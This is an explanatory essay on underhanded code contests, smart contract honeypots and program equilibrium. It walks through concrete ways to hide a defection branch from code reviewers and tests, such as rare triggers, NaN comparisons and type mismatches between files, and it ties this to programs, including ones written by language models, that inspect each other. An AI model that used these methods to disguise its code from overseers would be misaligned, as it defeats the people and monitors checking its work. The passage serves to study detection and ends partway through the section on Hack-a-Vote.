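# Underhanded code contests and smart contract honeypots as precedents for programs that hide what they do

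## Programs that read each other, and how one could hide a defection

Underhanded code is source code that looks clear and honest but contains a deliberate fault, which its author can pass off as a mistake if anyone finds it. Programmers have competed at writing it since 2004, when Daniel Horn ran a contest for simple vote-counting programs that miscount on election day. The better-known Underhanded C Contest ran with interruptions from 2005 to 2015, and its *FAQ* credits Horn's contest as the inspiration. Programmers have since used related techniques for profit on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs that can hold money. Some of these programs, called honeypot contracts, seem to let anyone take their funds but keep whatever a person pays in while trying to do so.

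In game theory, a program game is one in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it chooses a move. Theorists have shown that self-interested players can cooperate in such games where they would otherwise cheat each other. Most versions of this result depend on the programs reading each other accurately, so an author who disguises the cheating part of a program undermines the result. Underhanded code contests and smart contract honeypots show how people build such disguises and how often readers see through them.

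### Cooperation between programs with open source

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), in which language models write the competing programs, uses the traditional payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two rational players who meet once both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

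In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly, and a computer runs both programs. Tennenholtz took from John von Neumann the observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A program can therefore cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defect otherwise.

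Two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the comparison fails, the other player's copy defects, and the deviator gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Every player in a game has a threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least their threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium, because the programs can punish whoever deviates.

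Tennenholtz's program compares two strings of characters without working out what the other program will do. It still gets the right answer about behavior, because an exact copy of a program that cooperates with its copies will cooperate. If a player added a hidden cheating clause, the text would change and the programs would no longer match. Exact comparison is therefore very hard to fool, but it is also of little practical use. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that two such programs would defect against each other if they differed only in encoding. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice.

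Exact comparison also doesn't remove the need for someone to read the code, because both players must adopt the same text and somebody has to write it. In Tennenholtz's general construction, the program contains an index for the player who submits it, so the same text can produce different moves for different players. Whoever writes the shared text could use such an index to slip in a line that favors player 1. The comparison would still succeed because both players would have the same text, including that line.

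The programs that theorists designed to overcome this brittleness introduce the assumption of correct prediction. Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Each FairBot can therefore prove that the other will cooperate. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. Disguising a program gains nothing against FairBot, because at worst the disguise keeps FairBot from finding a proof, and then FairBot defects.

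Finding proofs takes a lot of computation, however, and Barasz and colleagues concede that runnable versions of their agents are often very far from efficient. Running the opponent to see what it does takes less. Oesterheld's program cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent does against it. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, the small probability ensures that the chain of simulations within simulations eventually stops. Simulation gives the right answer only if the simulated run reproduces the conditions of real play. An opponent whose move depends on the date, for example, could cooperate in the simulation and defect in real play a day later.

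Human auditors, analysis tools and language models mostly offer a judgment that a program looks as though it will cooperate, which is weaker than a proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call the full transparency of the classical theory a strong assumption, because real players usually have only partial access to one another. Disguised code raises a separate difficulty, because a reader with access to the whole program can still misunderstand what it does.

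### The concealed defection branch

A concealed defection branch is a part of a program that acts against the other party under some condition, called the trigger. The program's text leads a reader to overlook or excuse that part. Let H be an honest cooperator, D the disguised program and T the set of inputs that meet the trigger condition. D and H make the same move on every input outside T. On inputs in T, H cooperates and D defects. A program with a comment openly marking the defection could behave in the same way, so the concealment comes from how D is written.

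In the pure theory a program's only input is the opponent's source, so T is a set of opponents. Programs in use also take in dates, amounts and addresses, which gives an author more places to put a trigger. Here is an example in the style of the Python language:

```
def play(opponent_source, day):         # day runs from 1 to 365
    valid = day in range(1, 365)        # refuse malformed dates
    if valid and cooperates(opponent_source):
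        return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

The function `cooperates` stands for whatever method the player uses to read its opponent. The second line looks like a routine input check. But a Python range leaves out its upper end, so `range(1, 365)` stops at 364, and on day 365 the program defects against opponents that it has just found to be cooperative. Those cases are the trigger set. An honest version would use 366 instead of 365, and it would make the same moves in every other case.

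A reader who spots the error still can't tell from the five lines whether it was deliberate, because programmers often make this mistake. An accidental bug and an underhanded one can be identical, character for character, and differ only in the author's intent. In *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Wheeler (2020) found that many contest entries exploited common developer mistakes. He also cites an attacker's 2003 attempt to insert code into the Linux kernel that used a single equals sign, which sets a value in C, instead of a double equals sign, which compares two values.

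Obfuscated code is openly hard to read. Wheeler leaves it out of his study because reviewers can report at once that they do not understand it and can refuse to trust it for that reason alone. The announcement of the first Underhanded C Contest drew the same line. As Shostack + Friends Blog's *2005 Underhanded C Contest* (2005) relates, the organizers described their event as in many ways the exact opposite of the long-running contest for obfuscated C, and they asked for code "as readable, clear, innocent and straightforward as possible". (Horn's earlier event, confusingly, went by the name Obfuscated V Contest, though its entries were underhanded in the sense used here.)

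A honeypot contract contains an apparent weakness that its author wants the reader to notice. When the reader sends a payment to exploit it, a second, less visible mechanism keeps the money. Unlike an underhanded vote counter, which succeeds when an inspector finds nothing of interest, a honeypot works only if the inspector finds the bait and stops reading there.

### Why testing may miss the branch

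One might hope to do without reading and simply run the program many times. Suppose that each test draws its input at random, independently of the others, and hits the trigger with probability p. A single test misses with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one test exposes the branch is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

provided that the tester recognizes the bad move on seeing it.

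If each test of the program above draws the day at random from the year and uses a cooperative opponent, it reaches the hidden branch with probability p = 1/365. A hundred tests find the branch with probability 1 − (364/365)^100, or about 24 percent. Running 365 tests, an average of one for each day of the year, raises this to 63 percent. A tester needs 1,092 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding the branch and 1,679 for a 99 percent chance. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a guide to programming, works through a bug that occurs in one run out of ten, which takes only 44 runs to find with 99 percent probability.

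A trigger that fires on one day of the year protects a cheat poorly, because a thousand or so automatic tests are easy to run. With one extra comparison in the code, the author can make the branch open only when a 32-bit number in the input takes one particular value. That lowers p to about one in 4.3 billion. A million random tests then have roughly a 0.02 percent chance of finding the branch, and a 95 percent chance requires almost 13 billion tests.

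The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the tests can reach the trigger. The Underhanded C Contest's organizer recalls being impressed that programs as short as Horn's vote counters could fail on only one specific day, so that nobody noticed in testing. If someone tests such a program in October, with the computer's clock showing the true date, p = 0 for a trigger in November, however many times they repeat the test.

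Besides random testing, programmers can use symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns in place of values and works out which conditions lead down each path, so that a rare branch is no harder to reach than a common one. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, illustrate the limits of both methods with a small safety monitor. It has a fault that can occur only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about one in 176 inputs in normal use. Random testing uses nearly all its runs on inputs that cannot trigger the fault. Symbolic execution rules those inputs out in a single step but may get stuck on the rare branch if the condition there involves difficult arithmetic. Their tool combines the two methods, and on programs with rare, concentrated failures it needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than random testing alone. The paper deals with accidental faults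 under a known pattern of use, whereas an adversary can choose a condition that is both rare and hard to analyze.

Testing works much better when testers know which inputs to try. The obvious way to find out is to read the source code, since the branch that defects has to be somewhere in it. Testing therefore still depends on how well the reader understands the code.

### Smart contracts

Much of the evidence about readers with money at stake comes from Ethereum. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* defines a smart contract as a program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, with its code and data at a specific address. The contract has a balance. Users send it transactions that call its functions, and the code determines who receives what. Once the contract is running, users have only the control over it that the code grants them, and nobody can reverse an interaction with it. A contract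 can use information from outside the blockchain only if someone supplies it, so a trigger usually depends on something like the caller's address, the amount sent or a value in the contract's storage.

Programmers mostly write contracts in Solidity, as source code that people can read. A compiler translates the source into bytecode, the machine-level instructions that Ethereum executes, and the blockchain stores only the bytecode, as *Automating Comment Generation for Smart Contract from Bytecode* (2025) notes. Anyone can download the bytecode, but few people can understand much of it, so developers who want users to trust a contract upload the source to a public website such as Etherscan. According to *Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database* (2026), the site checks that the source compiles to the bytecode at the stated address and then displays it. This check prevents a developer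 from showing one program and running another, but it doesn't test whether the source itself is deceptive, so a contract with a concealed branch still passes.

Many smart contract authors don't publish their source code. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) examined the 50,000 Ethereum contracts that had received the most transactions since 2021 and found no public source for 7,328 of them, about 15 percent. Anyone who wants to read those contracts has to work from the bytecode.

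Nobody can normally edit a contract after deployment. This is part of the appeal, since a token would be worth little if its issuer could rewrite the ownership rules at will, but it also means that a developer who finds a bug may be unable to fix it at the same address. Some developers get around this with a proxy. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) describes an arrangement in which users interact with one contract while a second holds the working logic. If the owner can still point the proxy at a different second contract, the code that runs may differ from the code a user read earlier.

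An ordinary smart contract is thus quite similar to a submission in a program game. Its author commits to a text, the other party can inspect it before moving, and the outcome is final. The main difference is that the reading is usually one-way, with the person reading the contract.

### Three measures of a reader

Comparing human inspectors with tools and language models requires counting two kinds of error, because a reader can miss a disguised program or flag an honest one. Suppose a reader examines 1,000 programs, 20 of them disguised, and flags 18 of the disguised programs and 98 of the 980 honest ones.

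| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also called recall) | Share of disguised programs that the reader identifies | 18 of 20, or 90% |
| False alarm rate | Share of honest programs that the reader wrongly flags | 98 of 980, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of flagged programs that really are disguised | 18 of 116, or about 16% |

The reader in the example seems competent on the first two measures, yet five out of six accusations are false because honest programs are so much more common than disguised ones. If half of the 1,000 programs had been disguised, the same detection and false alarm rates would have given a precision of 90 percent. Precision on an evenly mixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how a tool would perform on all the contracts on a blockchain. In a program game the two errors also have different consequences, because a miss exposes the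 reader to exploitation and a false alarm loses a chance to cooperate. An underhanded programming contest alone can provide evidence about misses but not a false alarm rate, because every entry is disguised and the judges know it.

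## The Underhanded C Contest, 2005 to 2015

Daniel Horn announced his vote-counting contest in October 2004, about two weeks before the American presidential election. He said it was inspired by the existing obfuscated C contest and the electronic voting scandals of the time, and he told programmers not to send code that was obviously wrong (Horn, 2004, *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest*).

Horn explained in *The Obfuscated V contest* that judges would read all the programs on 2 November, election day, choose the one that looked most correct, and only then run it. It won if it miscounted; otherwise, the judges moved on to the next program. A separate category covered programs that cheated only on a particular date, which had to pass a test the day before. The false count had to favor one of the candidates, with a bonus for programs that still reported the right total number of votes.

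Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University, opened the Underhanded C Contest in June 2005. *The First Annual Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2005) offered beer as the prize. Craver kept Horn's central idea and set a new task for each contest. According to the contest's FAQ, C offers many ways to cause trouble at the hardware level. A C program handles the computer's memory directly, and the language does little to stop one part of a program from overwriting or misreading another part's data.

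Craver described the first four tasks in *2nd Underhanded C Contest Begins* and *2008 Underhanded C Contest Officially Open*, and the rest in his later announcements and results.

| Year | Apparent task | Hidden behavior | How a winning entry did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Process an image | Marks each image with a secret fingerprint | Left part of an array unset, so that it held leftovers from an earlier call (Natori Shin, one of three winners) |
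| 2006 | Count the words in a text file | Runs very slowly on one operating system | Measured the whole text again on every pass through a loop (Bobby Brogan) |
| 2007 | Encrypt a file | Fails between 0.1 and 1 percent of the time | Declared the clock function wrongly, so that calling it changed other data |
| 2008 | Black out part of an image | Lets someone recover the missing pixels | Replaced every digit with a zero but kept the number of digits (John Meacham) |
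| 2009 | Route airline luggage | Mishandles a bag after an employee types a certain comment | Left out a comma, so that a swear word in the comment deleted the record (Sam Blackburn) |
| 2013 | Measure the distance between two users of a social network | Gives the attacker access to strangers' accounts | Described one function differently in two files (Alex Olson) |
| 2014 | Copy messages that match a secret surveillance order | Reveals the surveillance to the user | Overfilled an audit record and so erased the date on which the user joined (Karen Pease) |
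| 2015 | Check whether a warhead contains nuclear material | Accepts a fake | Gave one type name two meanings in two files (Linus Åkesson) |

The 2008 contest drew over 100 entries, more than any earlier contest, and the 2013 and 2015 contests each drew over 40. Craver was often slow to judge the entries. He announced the winners of the 2009 contest in April 2013, and *2014 Winners* (Craver, 2015) gave the 2014 results on 1 June 2015. Programmers later held a similar contest for Solidity.

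### What earned points

Craver (2014) set out scoring rules in *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* and reused them almost unchanged in 2015. Shorter and more readable programs scored higher, because a fault is harder to hide in a few clear lines. Olson's winning program of 2013 had 54 lines, and Craver remarked that even solving the stated problem in so few wasn't easy. Tricks that rely on human perception, such as a letter l that looks like the digit 1, counted as much as technical tricks involving memory.

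A fault earned more points if it could plausibly pass as an honest mistake once found. A runner-up in 2009, who entered as RHays, wrote a function for comparing two pieces of text. C marks the end of a text with a special zero character, written `'\0'`, but RHays typed `'0'`, the ordinary digit, in one place. The program therefore dropped any luggage record whose comment began with the digit 0, including one in which "offered" was spelled with a zero instead of the letter o. Craver pointed out that the function also contained unnecessary comparisons, which made it look amateurish enough for the fault to pass as a beginner's error. Daniel Hartmeier's 2013 entry, which hid a line of working code inside what looked like a comment, failed on this count because Craver thought the line was obviously intentional once a reader noticed it.

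In the luggage task, the programmer and the airline employee who typed the comment both needed an excuse. Mason Malone's entry passed the comment to a database in a way that let the employee insert commands. The programmer could claim carelessness, but the employee's comment would look like an attack. In Blackburn's entry, the employee triggered the bug by swearing, which could be explained as anger. The program included a filter that replaced swear words with censored versions. Because the word list was missing a comma, C joined two neighboring entries, and the filter replaced "damn" with a nine-character string. The longer text could overflow the comment field into a flag that marked the record for deletion.

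In 2015 an entry also scored more if the cheating party could easily trigger the fault, if the trigger conditions rarely arose by accident, and if they didn't require suspicious code. The first two demands are difficult to meet together, since a condition that anyone can arrange may well come about by chance. Olson met both with a kind of user name that anyone could register but hardly anyone would choose innocently. His program gave any account whose name began with three exclamation marks access to everyone else's account.

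Code editors usually color comments, quoted text and commands differently, which can expose a command disguised as a comment. Craver therefore gave more points to faults that still looked harmless with this coloring. He also rewarded humor and spite, such as a fault placed in the routine meant to catch errors.

These rules selected the best disguises, but nobody used the contest to measure how often a disguise worked. The judges could have done so in 2015, when entrants had to put their explanations in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without them. But the published results don't include the number of faults the judges found unaided. There are only anecdotes. In the Underhanded C Contest's *2014* results, for example, a judge described staring at Domenico Andreoli's short entry without finding the bug. The bug was in a function that Andreoli had left out. A comment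 at the top mentioned that this function would download the user's profile picture, and a user who controlled the picture's web address could notice the download.

The judges' experience is a poor guide to ordinary code review. They knew what each fault was meant to achieve, so they had a better idea than most reviewers of where to look. But Craver's standard in 2006 was only that the code should pass "a cursory examination". The results pages describe the entries the judges found most interesting and omit most of the others. Wheeler later analyzed the published entries, but measuring ordinary reviewers' detection rate would require an experiment in which they don't know which programs are disguised.

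### Two early winners

The 2006 task was to write a program that counts how often each word occurs in a text file but takes a very long time on one operating system. Brogan's winning program, as the Underhanded C Contest's *2006* page shows, includes a loop that goes through the text one character at a time to find the longest word. Before each step, the program checks whether it has reached the end of the text:

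```
for (i = 0; i <= strlen(text); ++i)
```

The C function `strlen` finds the length of a text by reading it from the first character to the end marker. If a loop goes through a text of n characters and calls `strlen` in its condition, it checks that condition about n times. Each check reads all n characters, so the program reads about n × n characters in all. For a file of one million characters, that is a trillion. A computer that reads a billion characters per second would need about 17 minutes, and a file ten times as long would take a hundred times as long.

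Brogan's source code was the same on both systems, but on GNU/Linux the standard compiler removed the repeated calls. The program then measured the text only once, and the same machine would have finished the loop in a few thousandths of a second. On Windows the program still measured the text at every step. A reviewer who ran it only on Linux would have seen nothing wrong, and one who found the mistake would have had little reason to suspect malice, because the mistake is very common.

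For the 2008 contest, Craver asked for a program that blacks out a rectangle in an image but lets someone recover the hidden pixels. *2008 Winners* (Craver, 2009) reports that many entrants used one of two methods. Some scrambled the pixels with a sequence of numbers that looked random but could be reproduced by an attacker. Others attached the original data to the end of the output file, where image viewers ignore it. Both methods leave evidence, since it is odd to scramble pixels instead of erasing them, and someone might notice the extra data.

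Meacham's program sets every pixel in the rectangle to zero. He chose an image format that stores each pixel as three ordinary written numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue, with values that typically run from 0 to 255. His program goes through the file character by character. Outside the rectangle it copies each character, and inside the rectangle it writes a 0 in place of each digit. A pixel with the values

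7 40 255

therefore becomes

0 00 000

An image viewer reads 0, 00 and 000 as the same number and displays a black pixel. But the file still shows how many digits each original number had. One digit means the original value was 0 to 9, two mean 10 to 99, and three mean 100 or more. This gives only a coarse version of the original image, but it is enough to recover black text on a white page, where a black pixel is stored as 0 0 0 and a white one as 000 000 000.

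Meacham's program has no trigger, since it leaks information whenever it blacks out a rectangle. Testers who looked only at the resulting pictures would still miss the leak, because every picture would look correctly blacked out. Meacham also had an excuse ready. In a comment on Craver's post, he wrote that he needed to work character by character to get around a problem with a standard C function for reading lines, and that a version without the leak would have been more complicated or buggy.

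Linus Åkesson, who would win in 2015, came third that year with a program that attached the original image to the output. A missing pair of parentheses caused the leak. The faulty expression appeared to add support for a rare type of image with finer color, but the program failed on those images and leaked the ordinary ones. Craver drew a principle from it: "make the common case evil, and the uncommon case wrong." Reviewers who expect a hidden fault in a rarely used branch may overlook a leak that occurs on nearly every run.

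### The 2015 contest

The eighth contest concerned nuclear disarmament. Two fictional countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and each sends inspectors to check that the other is destroying real ones. The inspectors could scan a warhead for gamma rays and look at the spectrum, which shows how many rays the detector counted in each energy range, or bin. Plutonium and other relevant materials produce characteristic peaks. But the spectrum would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so the countries agree that a computer will compare it with a reference spectrum and show the inspectors only whether the two match.

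Entrants had to write the function that compares the test spectrum with the reference spectrum, given the number of bins and a threshold for how similar the two must be. The function had to work properly in general and reject spectra that didn't match, but it also had to accept a warhead without the nuclear material in some unusual situation that the host country could create. Entrants could assume that every measurement contained random noise and that nobody had tampered with the reference spectrum.

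Craver organized the contest with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. The problem has a precedent from the late 1970s when, according to the contest's FAQ, Gustavus Simmons found a potential vulnerability in a system that the United States and the Soviet Union had developed together to verify part of the SALT II arms treaty. His discovery led to his work on subliminal channels, which hide a message inside an apparently harmless one.

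*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) announced the winner on 3 February 2016. Craver had planned to publish the results on 15 January, a date that still appears in some summaries, but that day he announced a delay to give the Nuclear Threat Initiative time to look at the entries as actual inspectors would.

### NaN poisoning

About a third of the more than 40 entries relied on NaN, short for "not a number", a special value in the floating-point format that computers usually use to store fractional numbers. Undefined calculations such as 0/0 or the square root of −1 produce NaN, and most further calculations with NaN give NaN again. A comparison, however, has to be either true or false, and checking whether NaN is smaller or larger than some number gives false in both cases.

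A programmer can exploit this by making the detector compute NaN for a fake warhead and wording the final comparison so that "false" leads to a yes. Peter Eastman's entry measures the correlation between the two spectra, a standard score that reaches 1 when they rise and fall together. In simplified form, it ends like this:

```
correlation = covariance / (spread_test * spread_reference);
return (correlation < threshold ? 0 : 1);
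```

The last line returns 0, for no match, if the correlation is below the threshold, and 1 otherwise. Earlier, Eastman's program subtracts the normal background radiation from each bin and changes any negative result to zero. If a fake warhead's reading doesn't exceed the background in any bin, every bin ends up as zero. With no variation between bins, the correlation's numerator and denominator are both zero, and 0/0 gives NaN. Checking whether NaN is less than the threshold gives false, so the function returns 1, for a match.

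A programmer could just as naturally have written the last line the other way round:

```
return (correlation >= threshold ? 1 : 0);
```

The two versions give the same answer for every ordinary number. With NaN, this version returns 0 and rejects the fake. A reader who doesn't think of NaN will see no difference between the two.

The judges still kept most of these entries off their short list. Some entrants assumed that the host country could put a NaN directly into the input, which the judges considered infeasible. Others relied on overly contrived conditions. Many had left a division unguarded, and Craver wrote that, for a C programmer, seeing a division without a check for zero is like watching a toddler play with a steak knife. Such an oversight would attract the scrutiny that the author wants to avoid.

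Michael Dunphy tried to get around this problem by adding a check that doesn't work. One of his functions looks for zeros and invalid values and sets an error flag if it finds any. But because an `&` is missing, the function sets only a copy of the flag, and the original stays at zero. A reviewer who looks for a safety check will find one, and might not follow the flag back to where the program uses it.

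### Triggers in the data and in the surroundings

The judges sorted the entries by what triggered the fault. In a data-triggered attack, the host country presents an object whose spectrum has an unusual property. In an environment-triggered attack, the host country changes something about the computer, such as the clock or the owner of a file.

Philipp Klenze's entry, one of the few NaN programs that the judges singled out, is data-triggered. It compares the two spectra using the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events such as radioactive decays. The formula for the probability of a count k includes a number raised to the power k and the factorial of k. For counts approaching 2,000, these exceed the largest number the computer can store, and the calculation ends in NaN. Klenze worked out that the host needs a count of at least 1,686 in one bin and recommended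 aiming for 1,860, so that random variation would almost never spoil the attack. The host could reach that count by putting either a short-lived radioactive substance with a single strong peak or an X-ray device inside the fake.

Craver admired this because faults involving extreme values usually require absurd inputs. Josh Lospinoso's entry, for example, was supposed to check for infinite values with the C function `isinf`. In one place he left out the first letter and called `sinf`, which computes a sine. The typo is easy to miss, but it matters only if the sum of the squared readings is too large for the computer to store, and a real warhead would hardly produce such readings.

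Stephen Oman's entry is triggered by its environment. His program reads the start and end times of the scan and divides each count by the elapsed time to get counts per second. If the host sets the clock back far enough during the scan, the elapsed time is negative, and so is every value in the test spectrum. The program then checks the area under each peak by computing two ratios, both of which must be below a limit just above 1. The negative values make both ratios negative and therefore below the limit, so the fake passes.

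Testing the comparison on its own with realistic spectra would not expose Oman's fault, because no real spectrum contains negative counts. To expose the fault, a tester would also have to change the clock during a scan. Klenze's fault is easier to find because a single test with a strong enough peak would reveal it.

The Register's *Winning Underhand C Contest code silently tricks nuke inspectors* reports that the judges thought winding back the clock required too much tampering. Craver's account is more favorable to such attacks. The inspection experts who gave him feedback thought that nobody could completely rule out tampering, because somebody has physical custody of the machines. He still preferred data-triggered attacks overall, because they work without further assumptions about what the host can do to the computer.

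### Åkesson's detector

The winning program is data-triggered and 66 lines long. Åkesson (2016) published it in *Faking Fissile Material* with an innocent manual and an explanation of the trick, and invited readers to look for the flaw before reading the explanation.

As the manual describes it, the program first smooths each spectrum to remove noise. It then replaces each value with the difference between neighboring bins and smooths the result again. This leaves a list of numbers that are positive where the spectrum rises towards a peak and negative where it falls away. The program treats the two lists, A and B, as vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

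cos θ = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

Here A · B is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |A| is the square root of the sum of the squares of A's entries. The cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same shape and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Chemists use the same method to compare spectra, so a reviewer would have no reason to find it strange.

The cosine ignores the overall size of a spectrum, so a tiny amount of plutonium would match as well as a full warhead. The manual mentions this weakness and adds a second test, which requires the total radiation from the test object to reach a certain fraction of the total from the reference.

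Åkesson divided the program into a header file, which holds definitions for other files to share, and two files of working code. The lines that matter are these:

```
match.h:              typedef double float_t;
match.c:              #include "match.h"
spectral_contrast.c:  #include <math.h>  /* sqrt */
```

The line in `match.h` defines `float_t` as another name for `double`, an 8-byte number. The main file, `match.c`, includes this header and prepares the spectra as lists of 8-byte numbers. The file that computes the cosine, `spectral_contrast.c`, also uses the name `float_t` but doesn't include `match.h`. It includes the standard header `math.h`, with a comment noting that this is for `sqrt`, the square root function. But `math.h` also defines `float_t`, on most machines as `float`, a 4-byte number.

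So `match.c` passes a list of 8-byte numbers to a function that reads the same memory as if it held 4-byte numbers. A C compiler normally processes each file separately, and within each file the type name has a single, valid meaning. The fault arises because `spectral_contrast.c` leaves out the line that would include the second header. With both headers included, the compiler would have found two conflicting definitions and stopped with an error.

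#### How the numbers shrink

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction, like a number in scientific notation but with powers of 2. An 8-byte number has 1 bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the fraction. A 4-byte number has 1, 8 and 23. If a program reads the first half of an 8-byte number as a 4-byte number, the last three bits of the exponent are read as part of the fraction.

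Take the number 10, which equals 1.25 × 2³. The 8-byte format stores the exponent with 1,023 added, so it stores 1,026, or 10000000010 in binary. The 4-byte format uses only the first eight of these bits, 10000000, which stand for 128. It subtracts 127 and arrives at an exponent of 1. The three bits left over, 010, become the start of the fraction, and the original fraction of 0.25, or 01 in binary, follows them. The new fraction is 0.01001 in binary, which is 1/4 + 1/32 = 0.28125. The program therefore reads the number as

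1.28125 × 2¹ = 2.5625

The number 1,000 equals 1.953125 × 2⁹, and its stored exponent is 1,032, or 10000001000. The first eight bits stand for 129, which gives an exponent of 2. The three leftover bits are all zero, so they only push the original fraction three places to the right, which divides it by eight. The result is

(1 + 0.953125/8) × 2² = 4.4765625

The same calculation for two other numbers shows how flat the curve is:

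| Number stored | Number read |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 2.5625 |
| 100 | 3.390625 |
| 1,000 | 4.4765625 |

A thousandfold difference shrinks to a factor of about 2.4. Åkesson describes the effect as roughly taking the eighth root, because losing three bits divides the exponent by eight. Negative numbers shrink in the same way and keep their sign.

The second half of each 8-byte number holds the rest of the fraction. Radiation counts are whole numbers, and the significant digits of any count below about a million fit in the first half. The second half then contains only zeros, which the program reads as the number 0. Åkesson designed the smoothing to preserve this property, for example by averaging over 16 bins, since dividing by a power of 2 adds no digits to the fraction. The extra zeros appear at the same positions in both lists, so they don't affect the cosine.

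The shrinking changes the cosine. Suppose that after the preparation the reference has the values 1,000 and 10 in two bins, and a fake has 10 and 1,000. The true cosine is 20,000/1,000,100, or about 0.02, so a sound detector would reject the fake. With the shrunken values, the cosine is about 0.86, which is above the manual's recommended threshold of 0.6, so the faulty comparison accepts the fake. Each shrunken spectrum mostly retains the positions of its peaks but loses almost all information about their relative heights, which would reveal a fake.

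#### Why half of the spectrum disappears

The main file also passes the cosine function the number of values to read. If the spectrum has 1,000 bins, the list takes up 8,000 bytes, but the cosine function reads 1,000 values of 4 bytes each and stops after 4,000 bytes. It therefore reads only bins 1 to 500, and the right half of the spectrum has no influence on the cosine.

The test for total radiation is in `match.c`, where `float_t` has its intended meaning, so it correctly adds up all 1,000 bins. The host country can exploit this difference by leaving a small part of the nuclear material in the fake, which produces the expected peaks in the left half. It then adds another radioactive substance with strong peaks in the right half, which the cosine function never reads, to bring the total up to the required level.

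Åkesson tested this on 1,000 artificial materials. For each, he made a forgery from 10 percent of the real material and 90 percent of a random material with a strong peak on the right. A large proportion of these crude forgeries failed to fool the detector, but that hardly helps the inspectors, because the host can try many substances in private and use the one that works best. One forgery he shows in detail passes at any threshold up to 0.72, above the recommended 0.6.

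The manual reports a different test, with 1,000 pairs of scans of the same material and 1,000 pairs of different materials. The faulty detector separates the two groups well enough for the manual to recommend a threshold based on the results. An inspector who repeated that test would get the same reassuring result. An inspector who tried mixtures with strong peaks on the right would probably discover the problem soon, but would need a reason to try them.

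### Faults that lie between files

Craver liked the program because the attack works under realistic conditions without any tampering with the computer, and because a reader who misses the confusion over types will find nothing else suspicious in the code. A reviewer could read `match.c` line by line and correctly conclude that it does what the manual describes, and could do the same with `spectral_contrast.c`, which computes the cosine properly for a list of 4-byte numbers. Each file is correct on its own, but `float_t` means a different type in each. To find the fault, the reviewer has to check where each file gets its definition of `float_t`, and one of those definitions is in a system header that Åkesson didn't write or submit.

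Olson had won in 2013 with a similar mismatch. His program checks whether each of two accounts is valid. The main file declares that the checking function stores its answer as a 4-byte number, but a separate file defines it to store 8 bytes. The answer for the attacker's account therefore overwrites the next 4 bytes of memory, which hold the distance between the two users. If the attacker's name comes alphabetically before "!!INVALID!!", the answer is −1 and the distance also becomes −1. Olson stores distances as negative numbers, so the program treats the attacker as the victim's close friend. Craver considered the negative distances the program's one conspicuous feature.

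Pease's 2014 winner also depends on a system header. Her program keeps a small audit record and calls what looks like a function to check whether the current year is a leap year. The header defines this as a macro, which is text that the compiler pastes in wherever the name appears. The pasted text uses the year three times, and Pease replaced the year with the instruction that writes it to the audit record. The program can therefore write the year up to three times instead of once. Another fault, in a check of the computer's clock, sets the year to zero, which guarantees all three writes. The record overflows, and a later entry erases the date on which the user under surveillance joined the site. Users who know what to look for can tell from the missing date that someone is watching them.

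Reviewers who each read only one file of a program would struggle to find any of these faults. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* noted that arms control had no standards for writing or reviewing this kind of code, and no consensus on how to develop software that both sides could trust.

Even the complete source code may not determine what a program will do. Brogan's word counter was fast or slow depending on the compiler. Åkesson's detector cheats on 64-bit x86 and 32-bit ARM systems, but Åkesson warns that it doesn't work on 32-bit x86 Linux, where `float_t` has a third meaning. Two countries could confirm that their copies of the 66 lines are identical and still have detectors that behave differently.

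## How inspectors fared against planted code

In two exercises with voting software, some people planted faults in a program and others searched the code for them, so the exercises came closer than the contests to measuring how often readers find a planted fault. Wheeler later took 40 of the vote counters from Horn's 2004 contest and worked out how many a few simple checks would catch.

### Hack-a-Vote

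In *Hack-a-Vote*, Bannet, Price and colleagues (2004) describe an assignment for a graduate computer security course at Rice University. They had written a simple voting machine in about 2,000 lines of Java. A voter enters a PIN, picks a candidate in each race and confirms the choices. When the election closes, the program shuffles the ballots, saves them and displays the totals.

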